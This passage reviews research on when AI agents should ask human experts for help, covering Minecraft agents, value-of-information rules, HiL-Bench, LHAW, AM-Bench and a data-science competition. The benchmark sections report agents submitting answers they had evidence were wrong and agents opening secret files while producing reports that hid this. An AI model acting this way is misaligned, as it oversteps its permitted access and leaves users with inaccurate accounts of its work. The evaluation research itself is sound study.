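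At high limits, player time on the stone pickaxe levelled off at about 50 to 60 seconds. Wang and colleagues conclude that some human involvement is essential for complex tasks, but under their own rule, player time must fall to zero if the limit is high enough, because the agent then never asks. The plateau more likely means that most runs still led to at least one request, which took the player about a minute to handle. It doesn't show that only a person could have answered those requests.

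### What the researchers took out of the agent

Wang and colleagues adapted their agent from the one in *MP5* (Qin, Zhou and colleagues, 2023). The original agent had a memory of actions that had worked before and a "knowledge memory" of text from an online wiki, crafting recipes and players' tips from Reddit. It looked up relevant entries in the knowledge memory when it broke a task into steps.

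Wang and colleagues had good reason to remove the saved actions, but they also removed the knowledge memory, which Qin and colleagues' own tests indicate was by far the more important of the two. Those tests included five tasks that take six to nine steps, the same range as the hard tasks in the AHCE experiment.

| Version of MP5 | Average over the five tasks | Stone pickaxe | Iron ore |
|---|---|---|---|
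| Both memories | 76% | 80% | 60% |
| Without saved actions | 67% | 70% | 50% |
| Without written knowledge | 6% | 3% | 0% |
| Without either | 3% | 0% | 0% |

Written knowledge raised average success from 6% to 76%, a gain of 70 points. In the AHCE experiment, human players raised it from 10% to 82%, a gain of 72 points. The experiments differ, so the similarity is partly a coincidence, but such close gains make it hard to argue that written sources can't supply the knowledge an agent needs.

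The iron ore result also bears on Wang and colleagues' argument that a wiki can supply rules but not strategies. Qin and colleagues report that without the written knowledge, the agent failed to mine iron because it did not know where iron ore was likely to be. Knowing where to look is the same kind of knowledge as knowing to dig down for stone, and the agent got it from text.

Two features of MP5 complicate this comparison. When the agent's search found no close match in the knowledge memory, the researchers added a suitable entry by hand. People were therefore filling gaps in this system too, although each entry stayed available for later tasks. MP5 also chose from ten ready-made actions, including "dig down", so its designers had in effect given it the strategy as an option.

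MP5 had other advantages. It received its coordinates and information about the blocks right next to it, which Wang and colleagues withheld because a realistic agent would not have them. Its planner was GPT-4, and when Qin and colleagues replaced it with the weaker GPT-3.5, success on the same five tasks fell from 76% to 42%, even with both memories in place. So Wang and colleagues' agent might have scored well below 76% with its knowledge memory restored. They did not test that version, so it is unknown how much of the players' help the memory would have replaced.

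### Minecraft agents with other sources of knowledge

Other researchers have given Minecraft agents knowledge of the game without a live expert. In an early example, *Ghost in the Minecraft* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) built an agent around GPT-3.5. For each item it needed, the agent looked up crafting recipes and passages from a Minecraft wiki. The passages included practical advice, such as an efficient way to get cobblestone and the depth at which diamonds are most common.

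Zhu and colleagues ran 40 games with each version of the agent. The written knowledge raised the agent's success rate from 77.5% to 100% for a stone pickaxe, from 20% to 57.5% for an iron pickaxe, and from 5% to 35% for a diamond. When the agent could also reuse plans that had worked in earlier games, its success rate reached 95% for the iron pickaxe and 67.5% for the diamond.

The 77.5% is a good result for a 2023 model with no wiki or player to consult. It suggests that GPT-3.5 could usually supply basic rules of Minecraft, such as that stone requires a pickaxe. These rules are hardly long-tail knowledge, since the game had sold more than 238 million copies by then and players have written about it at length. Zhu and colleagues' agent also had precise data about its surroundings and hand-written scripts for its movements, so its success didn't depend only on the model's knowledge. Similarly,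 the 10% that Wang and colleagues' agent managed alone may partly reflect a weak planner and a controller that had to work from images.

*MineEvolve* (2026) more recently compared agents using current planners under the same rules. DEPS, an older system that keeps no store of experience, completed 68% of stone-level tasks with Qwen3.5-Flash as its planner and 72% with the much stronger GPT-5.5. The MineEvolve agent, which learns from its own earlier games, completed 95% with GPT-5.5. Stored knowledge therefore appears to have helped more than a better planner. The gap between the two agents was larger on iron-level tasks, where DEPS completed 20% and MineEvolve 60%, both with GPT-5.5. The agents also repair failing plans differently, so stored knowledge may not explain the whole gap.

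MineEvolve uses a monitoring program to track the agent's position, inventory and progress towards the goal. If the agent keeps moving without gaining anything, the program marks it as stuck. The system then searches its records of past failures for a "remedy", such as clearing the blocks in the way or taking another route, and the planner rewrites the unfinished part of the plan. Wang and colleagues' objection to a wiki therefore does not apply to all automated help, since MineEvolve combines stored advice with a program that can roughly detect when an agent is lost.

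A third approach is to train the knowledge into the agent. *HiSTEVE 1.0* (Tang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) trains a 7-billion-parameter model that can process images to play Minecraft with a keyboard and mouse. The model first learns facts about the game and what things in it look like. It then learns to imitate recorded play, and finally it practises in the game. The last stage improves the model's play using GRPO, the same algorithm that taught AHCE's questioning module to ask questions.

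HiSTEVE completed 85.0% of the short tasks in MineStudio Bench and 37.4% of those in OpenHA. It can also make an iron pickaxe from scratch. Training the controller was not enough for long tasks, so Tang and colleagues added a planner, a memory and a program that checks whether each step is complete. With the same trained controller, this full system succeeded more than twice as often as a version that moved to the next step after a fixed time.

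*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) describes Dreamer 4, an agent that learned from recordings of play without practising in the real game. Over 1,000 test games, it made a stone pickaxe in 90.1%, made an iron pickaxe in 29.0%, and found a diamond in 0.7%. *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (2026) reports an agent that found diamonds at nearly eight times that rate after training on the same kind of recordings.

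The next table compares the results for stone-level tasks without and with the source of knowledge in the second column.

| Agent | Source of game knowledge | Task | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AHCE (Wang and colleagues) | Player on request | Hard tasks (6–9 steps) | 10% | 82% |
| MP5 (Qin and colleagues) | Wiki, recipes, players' tips | Five tasks of 6–9 steps | 6% | 76% |
| Ghost in the Minecraft (Zhu and colleagues) | Wiki and recipes | Stone pickaxe | 77.5% | 100% |
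| *MineEvolve*, GPT-5.5 | Its own earlier games | Ten stone-level tasks | 72% (DEPS) | 95% |
| Dreamer 4 | Training on recorded play | Stone pickaxe | – | 90.1% |

### Why the scores can't rank the agents

Dreamer 4's 90.1% and AHCE's 82% are not directly comparable, because the AHCE figure is an average over several tasks, including mining iron ore, which is harder than making a stone pickaxe. The agents also differ. Some receive the exact positions of nearby blocks and choose from prepared actions, while others see only images and press keys.

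The rules of the tests differ as well. Qin and colleagues allowed ten minutes of game time and counted the agent's death as a failure. The tests in *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* last an hour, and an agent that dies comes back to life. *Experience-based Knowledge Correction for Robust Planning in Minecraft* (2025) describes a test world where ore can appear near the agent, making it much easier to find. It also allows 7,200 moves for a stone-level task and 36,000 for a diamond-level one. For reasons like these, both Qin and colleagues and Wang and colleagues decline to compare their scores with those of other systems.

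Comparisons within one system are more informative because the researchers change the source of knowledge and keep most other things the same. On stone-level tasks, the agent with more knowledge did better in all of these comparisons, whether the knowledge came from a player, a wiki or the agent's own experience. The AHCE experiment is therefore good evidence that live help can make an agent succeed when it lacks basic knowledge of the game. This supports the weakest of the three claims about replacement, that help is better than no help. The stronger claims, that help is better than written knowledge or makes training unnecessary, have not been tested in Minecraft, and the results from other agents give some reason to doubt them for tasks this simple.

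Live help might add more on harder tasks. Even with all its written knowledge, MP5 completed only 22% of diamond-level tasks, which take 12 or 13 steps. MineEvolve with GPT-5.5 completed 19% of its own diamond-level tasks. Wang and colleagues used tasks of at most nine steps, so they did not test whether a player's help could improve on these figures.

Low scores on long tasks don't necessarily mean that an agent lacks knowledge, though. An agent that knows what to do but carries out each step correctly only 90% of the time will complete a 13-step task about 25% of the time. Better advice would do little for that agent unless the advice also helped it recover from mistakes.

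## Can agents tell when they need help?

Agents became much better at telling when they need help during 2026. On HiL-Bench, which tests whether agents ask for details missing from their instructions, the best current models pass nearly 80% of tasks, about twice the score of Claude Opus 4.6, a leading model in April. There is far less evidence on whether agents can tell when they lack expertise, which they would need to do to call on a specialist at the right time.

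### When a question is worth asking

The Minecraft agent asked for help after four failures in a row, whether or not the player was likely to know the remedy. Decision theory has a better rule, which *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces to work by Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966. An agent should ask when it can expect the answer to improve the result by more than the question costs. For a task that either succeeds or fails, this means:

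(*p₁* − *p₀*) × *V* > *c*

Here *p₀* is the chance of success without the answer, *p₁* is the chance with it, *V* is the value of success, and *c* is the cost of asking, in the same units as *V*.

Suppose a correct count would save an hour for the client who wants to know the number of "quick pit stops", and answering a question would take the client five minutes. The agent has a 30% chance of guessing the right threshold, and its chance of success would rise to 90% if the client supplied it. Asking would therefore increase the expected time saved by 0.6 × 60 = 36 minutes, far more than the five minutes the client would spend answering.

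Now suppose the agent knows the threshold, but the database is so badly organised that the agent has only a 30% chance of writing a correct query. The client has never worked with the database and could raise that chance to 33% at best. Asking is worth at most 0.03 × 60 = 1.8 minutes, so the agent should keep working or find someone who knows the database. The agent is equally unsure in both cases, so a rule such as "ask when confidence falls below 50%" would make it ask in both and waste the client's time in the second.

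An agent may have good reason to ask for help even when it is confident. If it is 95% sure which of two databases to delete, and a mistake would lose 100 hours of work, a question that raises its confidence to 99% reduces the expected loss by four hours. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) proposes that people behave similarly, asking when their best available action risks a large loss compared with what they would do if fully informed.

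Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply the rule to agents that choose among many actions. The value of a question *q* is:

VoI(*q*) = Σ P(*y*) × max EU(*a* | *y*) − max EU(*a*)

The sum is over the possible replies *y*. EU is the expected value of an action *a*, with or without knowing the reply, and "max" picks the best action in each case. If the agent would do the same thing after every possible reply, the two terms are equal and the question has no value, however unsure the agent is.

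In one of Dong and colleagues' tests, agents asked yes-or-no questions to identify either an animal, worth 1 point, or a patient's disease, worth 10. Each question carried the same penalty in both games. An agent using the rule kept asking about the disease for several rounds after a confidence threshold would have stopped it. The rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 combinations of task, model and question penalty.

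The rule is only as good as its probabilities. Here the models estimated these themselves, less reliably for diseases than for animals. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and the highest penalty for asking questions, following the rule scored −0.96, while never asking would have scored 0.

Sometimes the agent can act and let the person correct it. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) includes this option in its version of the rule, and asking first then often has no advantage. In a household planning test where the agent could not count on corrections, the paper's method satisfied 56% to 59% of a simulated user's preferences. A model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. Ordinary reasoning models adapted poorly and asked less the longer they reasoned, so longer reasoning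 doesn't by itself make an agent better at judging when to ask.

### HiL-Bench

Trinh and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests for AI developers, released HiL-Bench in April 2026. Half of its 300 tasks involve changing software, and half involve writing SQL database queries. Each task has three to five gaps, for a total of 1,131 across the benchmark, and an agent can pass a task only if it fills every gap in it.

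Most of the gaps become apparent only as the agent works. When Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the SQL requests without access to the databases, the share of gaps it asked about fell from 61% to 11%. An agent therefore can't do well by asking all its questions before it starts.

The language model Llama 3.3 70B plays the human. It replies only "irrelevant question" when a question doesn't target one of the hidden details. It also rejects very broad questions and gives at most one answer at a time. In a check against human judgements, it recognised 91% of valid questions, so agents occasionally got no answer to a valid one.

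Trinh and colleagues score the questions as well as the finished work. Precision is the share of the agent's questions that target a real gap, and recall is the share of gaps that its questions resolve. Ask-F1 combines them:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a task has five gaps and an agent resolves four of them by asking 50 questions. Its recall is 80%, but its precision is only 4/50, or 8%, so its Ask-F1 is 2 × 0.08 × 0.8 / 0.88, about 14.5%. An agent that resolved the same four gaps with four questions would score 89%.

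Both agents would fail the task, since each missed a gap. Ask-F1 also gives precision and recall equal weight, regardless of how disruptive a question is. Under the decision rule, 46 wasted questions do little harm if each takes a second to dismiss and a failed task has serious consequences, but even a few are too many if each interrupts a surgeon.

The table gives the April results. Success means the agent passed in at least one of three attempts. "Full information" means the agent received all the hidden details at the start.

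| Model | SQL: full information | SQL: must ask | SQL: Ask-F1 | Software: full information | Software: must ask | Software: Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 57.5% | 69.1% | 9.4% | 29.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 44.5% | 84.7% | 5.3% | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 32.1% | 67.3% | 1.3% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 22.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% | 33.2% |

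These models could do most of the work when they had the details, so they scored low mainly because they failed to get them. But the drop in scores exaggerates how badly they judged individual gaps, because missing one gap fails the whole task. Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the gaps in the SQL tasks, which had about four each. If it had an independent 61% chance of resolving each gap, it would resolve all four in about 14% of runs, and in at least one of three runs about 36% of the time, close to the 39.3% it achieved.

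All four models had more trouble with the software tasks, where none resolved more than 37% of the gaps. Trinh and colleagues suggest that models know so much about general engineering practice that they fill gaps with confident guesses. An undefined business term in a database is easier to recognise as a gap. If this explanation is right, pre-loaded knowledge can make an agent less likely to notice when it needs help.

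### How the models failed

Trinh and colleagues used a language model to sort more than 3,600 failed runs by cause, and checked samples of its work by hand. The GPT models mostly acted on false assumptions without detecting any gap in their knowledge. They asked fewer than two questions per task on average. In one case, GPT-5.4 built its query on a column called "economic_resilience" despite having information that the column did not exist in the production database.

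Claude Opus 4.6 noticed problems more often but didn't always act on them. In 20 of its failed SQL runs, it pursued the wrong goal or made something up, even though it could have asked for help. In eight of those runs, it had clear evidence that its answer was wrong and submitted it anyway. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked the most questions on SQL, 6.6 per task, but only about 36% targeted a real gap.

Trinh and colleagues conclude that poor help-seeking is a property of the model, not the task. Their later work shows that it also depends heavily on the harness, the software that runs the model and gives it tools and instructions. In *HiL-Dynamics* (May 2026), Trinh, Luu and colleagues ran HiL-Bench tasks in commercial coding products. With default settings, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5 passed 7%, and Anthropic's Claude Code running Opus 4.7 passed 3%. The products have built-in tools for asking questions,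 but some discourage or block the agent from using them once it has finished planning and started the work.

The researchers then added a simpler question tool and stern instructions, including a warning that the agent would fail the task if it did not ask. Codex rose from 7% to 53%, and its average number of questions rose from 0.5 to 4.7. GPT-5.5 could evidently recognise many of the gaps, but it usually did not ask about them until instructed to.

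Claude Code improved much less, to 15% at best. The original wording let the agent skip a question if it thought the existing code contained the answer, and Claude Code did so too often. It responded better to an instruction that closed this loophole. No single set of instructions worked best for every product, so a developer who changes the model or the harness may have to tune them again.

### Training an agent to ask

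Trinh and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3 32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, to ask better questions. They trained it on 120 tasks from either the SQL or the software half of HiL-Bench. The model earned 0.3 points for each question that targeted a gap and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of each task, it also earned points equal to the share of gaps it had found, so finding three out of four added 0.75.

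Under these rewards, a successful question in a task with four gaps earns 0.3 plus another 0.25 at the end, for a total of 0.55. A failed question incurs a penalty of 0.1. If *p* is the chance that the question succeeds, asking has a positive expected reward when 0.55*p* > 0.1(1 − *p*), or when *p* is above about 15%. The model therefore has an incentive to ask even when the question will probably fail. A developer whose experts are expensive would need a larger penalty.

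After training, the model asked more relevant questions, found more gaps and passed more of the 30 held-out tasks in each half. Training only on SQL tasks also improved its questions on software tasks, and vice versa, though these gains were smaller. Trinh and colleagues infer that the model learned a general ability to detect uncertainty it could not resolve alone.

The transfer is encouraging, because a developer could not train an agent separately for every subject in the long tail. But both halves of HiL-Bench hide several exact details in every task and use the same simulated human to answer questions. Some of the transfer may come from learning that HiL-Bench tasks are always incomplete. A stronger test would try the trained model on tasks where some requests need no questions.

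### Newer models

On Trinh and colleagues' leaderboard, Muse Wonder 1.0 now scores 79.7%, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 77.3%, GPT-6 Astra scores 65.3%, and the older GPT-5.4 scores 9.7%. Opus 4.6 scores 38.3% there but only 24% in the April paper, so leaderboard scores can be compared only with one another. Even so, the paper's conclusion that no leading model recovers more than a fraction of its full performance no longer holds.

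The leaderboard does not include scores for models given full information, so it is unclear how many of the remaining failures come from not asking for help. Scale AI has published 200 of the 300 tasks. If developers trained on them, or on close imitations, the new scores may overstate how well these models would ask for help in an unfamiliar setting.

Models have not consistently become better at asking for help as their general ability has improved. GPT-5.6 Sol scores 32.3%, below the older GPT-5.5 at 39.7%, and Claude Opus 4.8 scores below Opus 4.7, though these differences are not much larger than the margins of error.

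### When the agent can manage alone

HiL-Bench can't show whether an agent avoids asking for help it doesn't need, because every task has at least three gaps that only the simulated human can fill. An earlier Scale AI benchmark from February, *LHAW*, is better suited to testing this. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) deleted details from complete tasks and ran agents on the altered versions to find out which deletions mattered. Of 100 altered coding tasks, agents always failed on 31, reliably worked out the missing detail on 35, and had varied results on the other 34.

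The table compares two models on these coding tasks and on 100 tasks that require many different software tools. Success again means passing in at least one of three attempts.

| Tasks | Model | Runs in which it asked | Success without a simulated user | Success with one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | GPT-5.2 | 81% | 69% | 91% |
| Coding | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11% | 79% | 79% |
| Tool use | GPT-5.2 | 97% | 42% | 74% |
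| Tool use | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 39% | 71% |

On coding tasks, GPT-5.2 gained 22 points when it could ask for help, while Sonnet 4.5 gained none. Sonnet had less room to improve because it had the highest score without help of any model tested. But it still failed 21% of the tasks, and GPT-5.2 solved 91% with help, so Sonnet probably asked too little.

Sonnet's reluctance to ask for help depended on the task. On the tool-use tasks, it asked in most runs and gained 32 points, the same as GPT-5.2. Pu and colleagues calculate that Sonnet gained more than twice as much per question. An expert with limited time would therefore rather work with Sonnet on these tasks, although the two models' success rates are nearly the same.

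Agents also responded to what they were told about the user's time. When the instructions described a supervisor who was waiting to answer, Sonnet asked 266 questions over 300 runs, and the simulated user's help raised its average progress by 25.6 points. When they described a busy executive, it asked 124 questions and gained 16.7 points, so it kept about two-thirds of the benefit with less than half as many questions. It also asked most often about details it could not do without, which is roughly what an agent following the decision rule would do.

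Pu and colleagues also found that replacing a detail with vague words, such as "the file", sometimes hurt agents' performance more than deleting it. Vague wording let the agent assume it knew which file the user meant, whereas a deletion was easier to notice.

### The gaps agents overlook

If agents notice some gaps more easily than others, they may ask about conspicuous gaps instead of important ones. The best evidence for this comes from *AM-BENCH*, a benchmark published in October (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026). It modifies 48 tasks so that the goal, the context (such as which data to use) or the restrictions on the agent's actions are unclear or missing. Huang, Li and colleagues ran five models in four harnesses, for 20,160 runs in all.

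Nobody answered the agents' questions, so Huang and colleagues estimated what answers would have achieved. They replaced the result of each run in which an agent asked a question with the same agent's average result on the complete version of the task. This assumes that the answer would have supplied everything missing and that the agent would have used it well. The table shows the versions with missing information.

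| What was missing | Runs in which the agent asked | Success | Estimated success with answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 76.5% | – |
| Goal | 31.8% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context | 15.6% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Restrictions | 4.9% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

Agents asked least often about missing restrictions, even though these lowered success the most. Unlike a missing goal, which leaves an agent hardly able to start, missing restrictions don't prevent it from finishing the job and breaking a rule along the way. When restrictions were missing, agents completed the work in 77.5% of runs, slightly more often than with full instructions, but they broke a rule in every one of those completed runs.

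It is harsh to fail an agent for breaking a rule it was never told, but some of these rules protected secret or private information, and a careful employee might have asked before opening it. In one task with unclear restrictions, an agent had to write a report from a website's access logs. In some runs, the agent also opened files that the complete instructions had identified as secret. The finished reports were byte-for-byte identical, so a client who saw only the report would not have known that the agent had opened those files.

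The harness again had a large effect on how often agents asked for help. Averaged over the incomplete versions, agents asked in 26.6% of runs in the NullClaw harness and in 8.5% to 10.7% of runs in the other three. An organisation that wants agents to ask more often may therefore achieve a larger increase by changing the harness than by switching models.

### Missing expertise leaves fewer clues

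HiL-Bench, LHAW and AM-Bench mostly withhold private information. They take a complete request and hide part of it, so the agent can often see a sign of the gap, such as an undefined term. By contrast, a request for a stone pickaxe contains no sign that the agent must make a wooden one first.

The LHAW category closest to expertise is missing context, which includes domain knowledge, business logic and jargon. On the tool-use tasks, the five models passed 75% to 92% of these versions without asking, compared with 31% to 49% when the missing detail was a threshold or a data source. Only about a dozen versions were missing context, but the models seem to have already had most of the background they needed, so the result is weak evidence of what they would do without it.

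None of this shows how often an agent would recognise that a legal argument or a diagnosis is beyond it. An agent might do well on HiL-Bench by checking each request for undefined terms, but it would have to judge its own work to notice a flaw in its medical reasoning.

### Predicting failure during the task

An agent might compensate for the lack of clues by estimating its chance of success as it works, whatever the cause of its trouble. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) develops this idea as "Bayesian self-escalation", in which a small model watches for signs that it will fail and hands the task to a stronger model if its chance of success looks low enough. The helper in the paper is another model, but the mathematics would also apply to a human expert who takes over the task.

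Let *B* be the agent's estimated chance of getting the task right, *q* the helper's chance, *L* the cost of a wrong result and *γ* the cost of calling the helper. At the end of its work, the agent can submit its own result, with an expected loss of (1 − *B*)*L*, or hand over, with an expected loss of *γ* + (1 − *q*)*L*. Handing over is better when:

*B* < *q* − *γ*/*L*

This is the earlier decision rule, (*q* − *B*)*L* > *γ*, rearranged. If the helper is right 90% of the time and the penalty for a call is 15% of the penalty for a mistake, the agent should call the helper when its confidence is below 75%. With a helper who is right only 70% of the time, the threshold falls to 55%, so an agent that is 60% sure should call the first helper but not the second.

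Earlier in the task, the agent can also wait for more evidence. In Shaikh's simulation of a 40-step task where each step used few resources, the best threshold stayed between about 2% and 8% until the final step, then jumped to 75%, so the agent should hand over early only if it is almost certain to fail. When each step uses many resources, the best policy can be to hand over much sooner.

The agent updates *B* using Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a probability based on evidence. The evidence might be how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next words, a rough sign of uncertainty. Suppose the agent starts with a 60% chance of success, or odds of 3 to 2, and then produces a signal that is twice as common in failing runs as in successful ones. The odds halve to 3 to 4, so its chance of success falls to about 43%. Developers use earlier runs with known results to learn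 how much weight to give each signal.

All of this depends on the agent being calibrated, which means, for example, that it succeeds on about 70% of the tasks to which it gives a 70% chance of success. Shaikh proves that, if the agent uses the threshold at which finishing and handing over cost the same, errors in its estimates raise its expected cost by at most the average size of those errors times *L*, the cost of a wrong result. If the estimates are off by 10 percentage points on average, the increase is at most a tenth of *L*.

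The most damaging error is to be confidently wrong. Shaikh simulated this by giving some failing runs the same signals as successful ones. As the share of such runs among the failures rose from zero to 30%, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%. The rate at which the agent called for help also fell, from 47% of tasks to 37%, because the runs that most needed help looked fine. Adjusting the threshold can't solve this, since the agent can't tell those runs from successful ones.

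Shaikh also ran a small test with real models on 257 short programming tasks. The 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder solved 62.3% of them, and the 7-billion-parameter version solved 80.9%. When the smaller model could hand a task to the larger one partway through, it did so on 37% of the tasks, and the pair solved 74.7% of all 257. The pair generated slightly less text than the smaller model would have alone, because the smaller model abandoned failing attempts early. That comparison counts text from both models equally, although the larger one costs more to run.

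The estimates in this test were useful but far from perfect. Given one task the small model solved and one it failed, the completed estimates ranked the solved one higher about 76% of the time. The larger model also failed 43 of the 97 tasks that the small model failed. On those 43, low confidence was justified, but calling the helper would have been a waste. To avoid such calls, the agent would need to estimate the helper's chance of success on each task as well as its own, but Shaikh's method treats the helper as equally reliable on every task.

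Calibration is likely to be hardest for long-tail knowledge, because a model that has never learned a rule may break it without showing any uncertainty. Even on an ordinary command-line task, Qwen3.5-9B mistook nearly all of its failures for successes. In Shaikh's simulation, 25 labelled runs were enough to learn good estimates, but the simulated signals separated success from failure very clearly. In a specialised field, developers may have few past runs and no automatic tests to grade them. An expert would have to do the grading, so calibration would take up expert time before the agent asked for any help.

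## What do human experts add on professional tasks, and when do they mislead?

Asking at the right moment helps only if the person's answer is better than what the agent would have done alone. The Minecraft players knew the game far better than their agent did. On professional tasks, people's advantage is smaller, and sometimes the AI does better. In a data-science competition, the best teams of people using AI beat every AI system that worked alone, though the systems had far less time. In medical diagnosis, Microsoft's system is more than twice as accurate as physicians on very hard cases. An agent can still learn from a less accurate expert, but it then needs a way to recognise bad advice.

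### A data-science competition

*AgentDS Technical Report* (Luo, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition with 17 challenges in six industries: commerce, food production, healthcare, insurance, manufacturing and retail banking. Entrants received data about past cases and had to make predictions about new ones, such as which patients would return to hospital or which insurance claims were fraudulent. Twenty-nine teams, with 80 members in total, competed for ten days in October 2025 and could use any AI tools they liked. Luo and colleagues later ran AI systems on the same challenges without people.

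The researchers generated the data themselves and put some of the most useful information in photographs, text and other files outside the main table. They also checked that a standard method applied to the table alone did worse than one that made informed use of the other files. Because the challenges were designed to reward industry knowledge, they are a good test of whether AI systems can apply it, but a poor guide to how often ordinary data science requires it.

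Each challenge has its own measure of accuracy, so the overall score uses ranks. An entrant who places *r*th among *n* entrants in a challenge earns:

*q* = (*n* + 1 − *r*) / *n*

First place scores 1 and last place scores 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of entrants. With 15 entrants, fifth place scores 11/15, or about 0.73. A team that skips a challenge scores zero for it. The overall score averages these scores within each industry and then across the six industries.

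The table shows where each AI system would have placed among the 29 teams. The agents could run and revise their programs. In the "one attempt" rows, a model wrote a program for each challenge but could not run it.

| Entrant | Overall score | Place |
|---|---|---|
| Best team | 0.860 | 1st |
| MorphMind (agent) | 0.510 | 9th |
| Claude Code (agent) | 0.458 | 10th |
| GPT-5.5 (one attempt) | 0.415 | 11th |
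| Claude Opus 4.7 (one attempt) | 0.391 | 11th |
| Julius AI (agent) | 0.382 | 11th |
| GPT-4o (one attempt) | 0.183 | 14th |
| Median team | 0.156 | 15th |

All three agents used Claude Opus 4.7 as their underlying model. MorphMind, the best of them, comes from a company that two of the researchers belong to.

Luo and colleagues conclude that agents struggle with domain-specific reasoning, that human expertise remains essential, and that people and AI together outperform either alone. The competition didn't fully test the last claim because every team could use AI, leaving no human-only group for comparison.

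The other two conclusions depend on an unequal comparison. An agent had ten minutes per challenge, or less than three hours for all 17, while teams of up to four people had ten days. A team could also submit up to 100 entries per challenge and see the score of each. Some of the teams' advantage may therefore come from extra attempts, and only a run with a much longer time limit could show how much. But the best AI systems used models released about six months after the competition, so they had better AI than the teams did.

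The comparison with the median team makes the AI systems look better than they are. Claude Code scored nearly three times as much as the median team, but the median is low mainly because many teams skipped challenges. A team that finished in the middle on every challenge in two industries and skipped the other four would score about 0.17. On average, Claude Code beat a little under half of the teams that entered a given challenge.

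Eight teams beat every AI system, the best of them by a large margin. This is good evidence that skilled people working with the AI of 2025 could do much better than an agent given ten minutes, but weaker evidence that agents lack knowledge only people can supply.

### What the people contributed

According to the teams' reports, people mostly chose the direction and left the programming to AI. In the healthcare challenges, several participants compared patients' vital signs with medically normal ranges and measured how stable they were over time. Others added business rules, such as credit-risk thresholds. Several teams rejected elaborate methods that AI tools proposed after finding that the methods lowered accuracy on data set aside for testing. Some chose a model that scored slightly worse on that data because they suspected the better-scoring one would do badly on new cases.

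Little of this is long-tail knowledge. Textbooks give the normal ranges for vital signs, and Claude Opus 4.7 can almost certainly state them. The AI systems seem to have lacked the idea of using such knowledge here, much as the Minecraft agent lacked the idea of digging down. They tended to apply a standard method to the main table and made little use of the photographs and documents. A few written sentences telling them to look at the photographs and compare vital signs with normal ranges might have narrowed the gap.

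The participants also decided when to step in. Several of the top teams looked for the main weakness in the current approach, such as a difference between the training and test data, and then told the AI what to fix. With on-demand help, by contrast, the agent decides when to ask. An agent that fits a standard model and submits a valid file sees no error message, so it has no obvious reason to ask for help. The competition is therefore better evidence for keeping a person in charge than for letting an agent ask one for help when it gets stuck.

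Polished work can hide its weaknesses from non-experts as well. In *Trust at Your Own Peril*, Topcu, Husain and colleagues (2025) had language models write parts of the design documents for an engineering project that a human expert had already documented. With careful prompting, the results were good enough that a program that compares texts by meaning could not tell them from the expert's work. But a close reading showed that the AI documents fixed requirements too early, gave numerical estimates without any basis, and specified too much. These models are now old, and current ones may make fewer such mistakes. But when an agent does make them, no step fails, so nothing prompts it to ask for help, and an expert would have to review its work without being asked.

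### Experts describe their own skill imperfectly

The teams' accounts of what they contributed may be incomplete, since some of their knowledge is probably tacit. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) tested how well experts can explain such knowledge in mathematics tutoring. It used real tutoring conversations with children in their first five years of school. Each conversation ended with a mistake by the child, and expert teachers had written how they would have replied.

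Earlier researchers had also interviewed four expert tutors and turned their explanations into a three-step guide. Cho and colleagues compared this guide with three that GPT-4o wrote when asked to extract the experts' thinking process. GPT-4o wrote one using only its general knowledge. For the other two, it also had 320 of the conversations, with replies from both novices and experts. One of those two guides had to have exactly three steps.

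They then tested the guides in two studies. In the first, GPT-4o used each guide to reply to 122 mistakes that hadn't been used to write the guides. In the second, people who had never tutored mathematics, 85 to 99 per group, read a guide and replied to five mistakes each. GPT-4o graded all the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and caring, and in the first study also for how human they sounded. The table gives the average grades. In the last column, a smaller number means that novices came closer to the experts.

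| Guide | GPT-4o's gain over having no guide | Novices' shortfall from experts |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.84 |
| From interviews with experts | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o, general knowledge only | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o, from conversations, three steps | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o, from conversations, free format | 0.72 | −0.09 |

The free-format guide drawn from conversations beat the experts' own guide in both studies. Cho and colleagues take this as support for Polanyi's view of tacit knowledge, and as evidence that a model can infer from experts' actions some of what they leave unsaid.

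The details support a more modest conclusion, because the new guide improved on the experts' guide mainly in the caring grade, and its gain in usefulness was small enough to be due to chance in both studies. The new guide told tutors to begin by acknowledging the child's effort and to end with encouragement, while the experts' guide listed encouragement as one of ten possible strategies. About 60% of novices' replies written with the new guide opened with something like "Great job" or "Good try".

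That advice can be written without a language model, because teaching guides routinely include it. When Cho and colleagues gave GPT-4o general tips from university and college teaching pages, its replies were graded at least as caring as with the new guide, but clearly less useful, by 0.4 and 0.6 points. Subtracting the published differences suggests that the experts' guide was also more useful than the tips, by about 0.2 and 0.4 points. The interviewed experts had therefore explained much of what is specific to teaching mathematics, but had given the routine advice too little prominence.

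The study gives some support to asking experts about particular cases, as an agent does when it asks for help during a task. The best guide came from experts' replies to actual mistakes, and the weaker one came from their general account of how they work. But the guides also differed in format, since the better one gave concrete steps that a novice could follow immediately.

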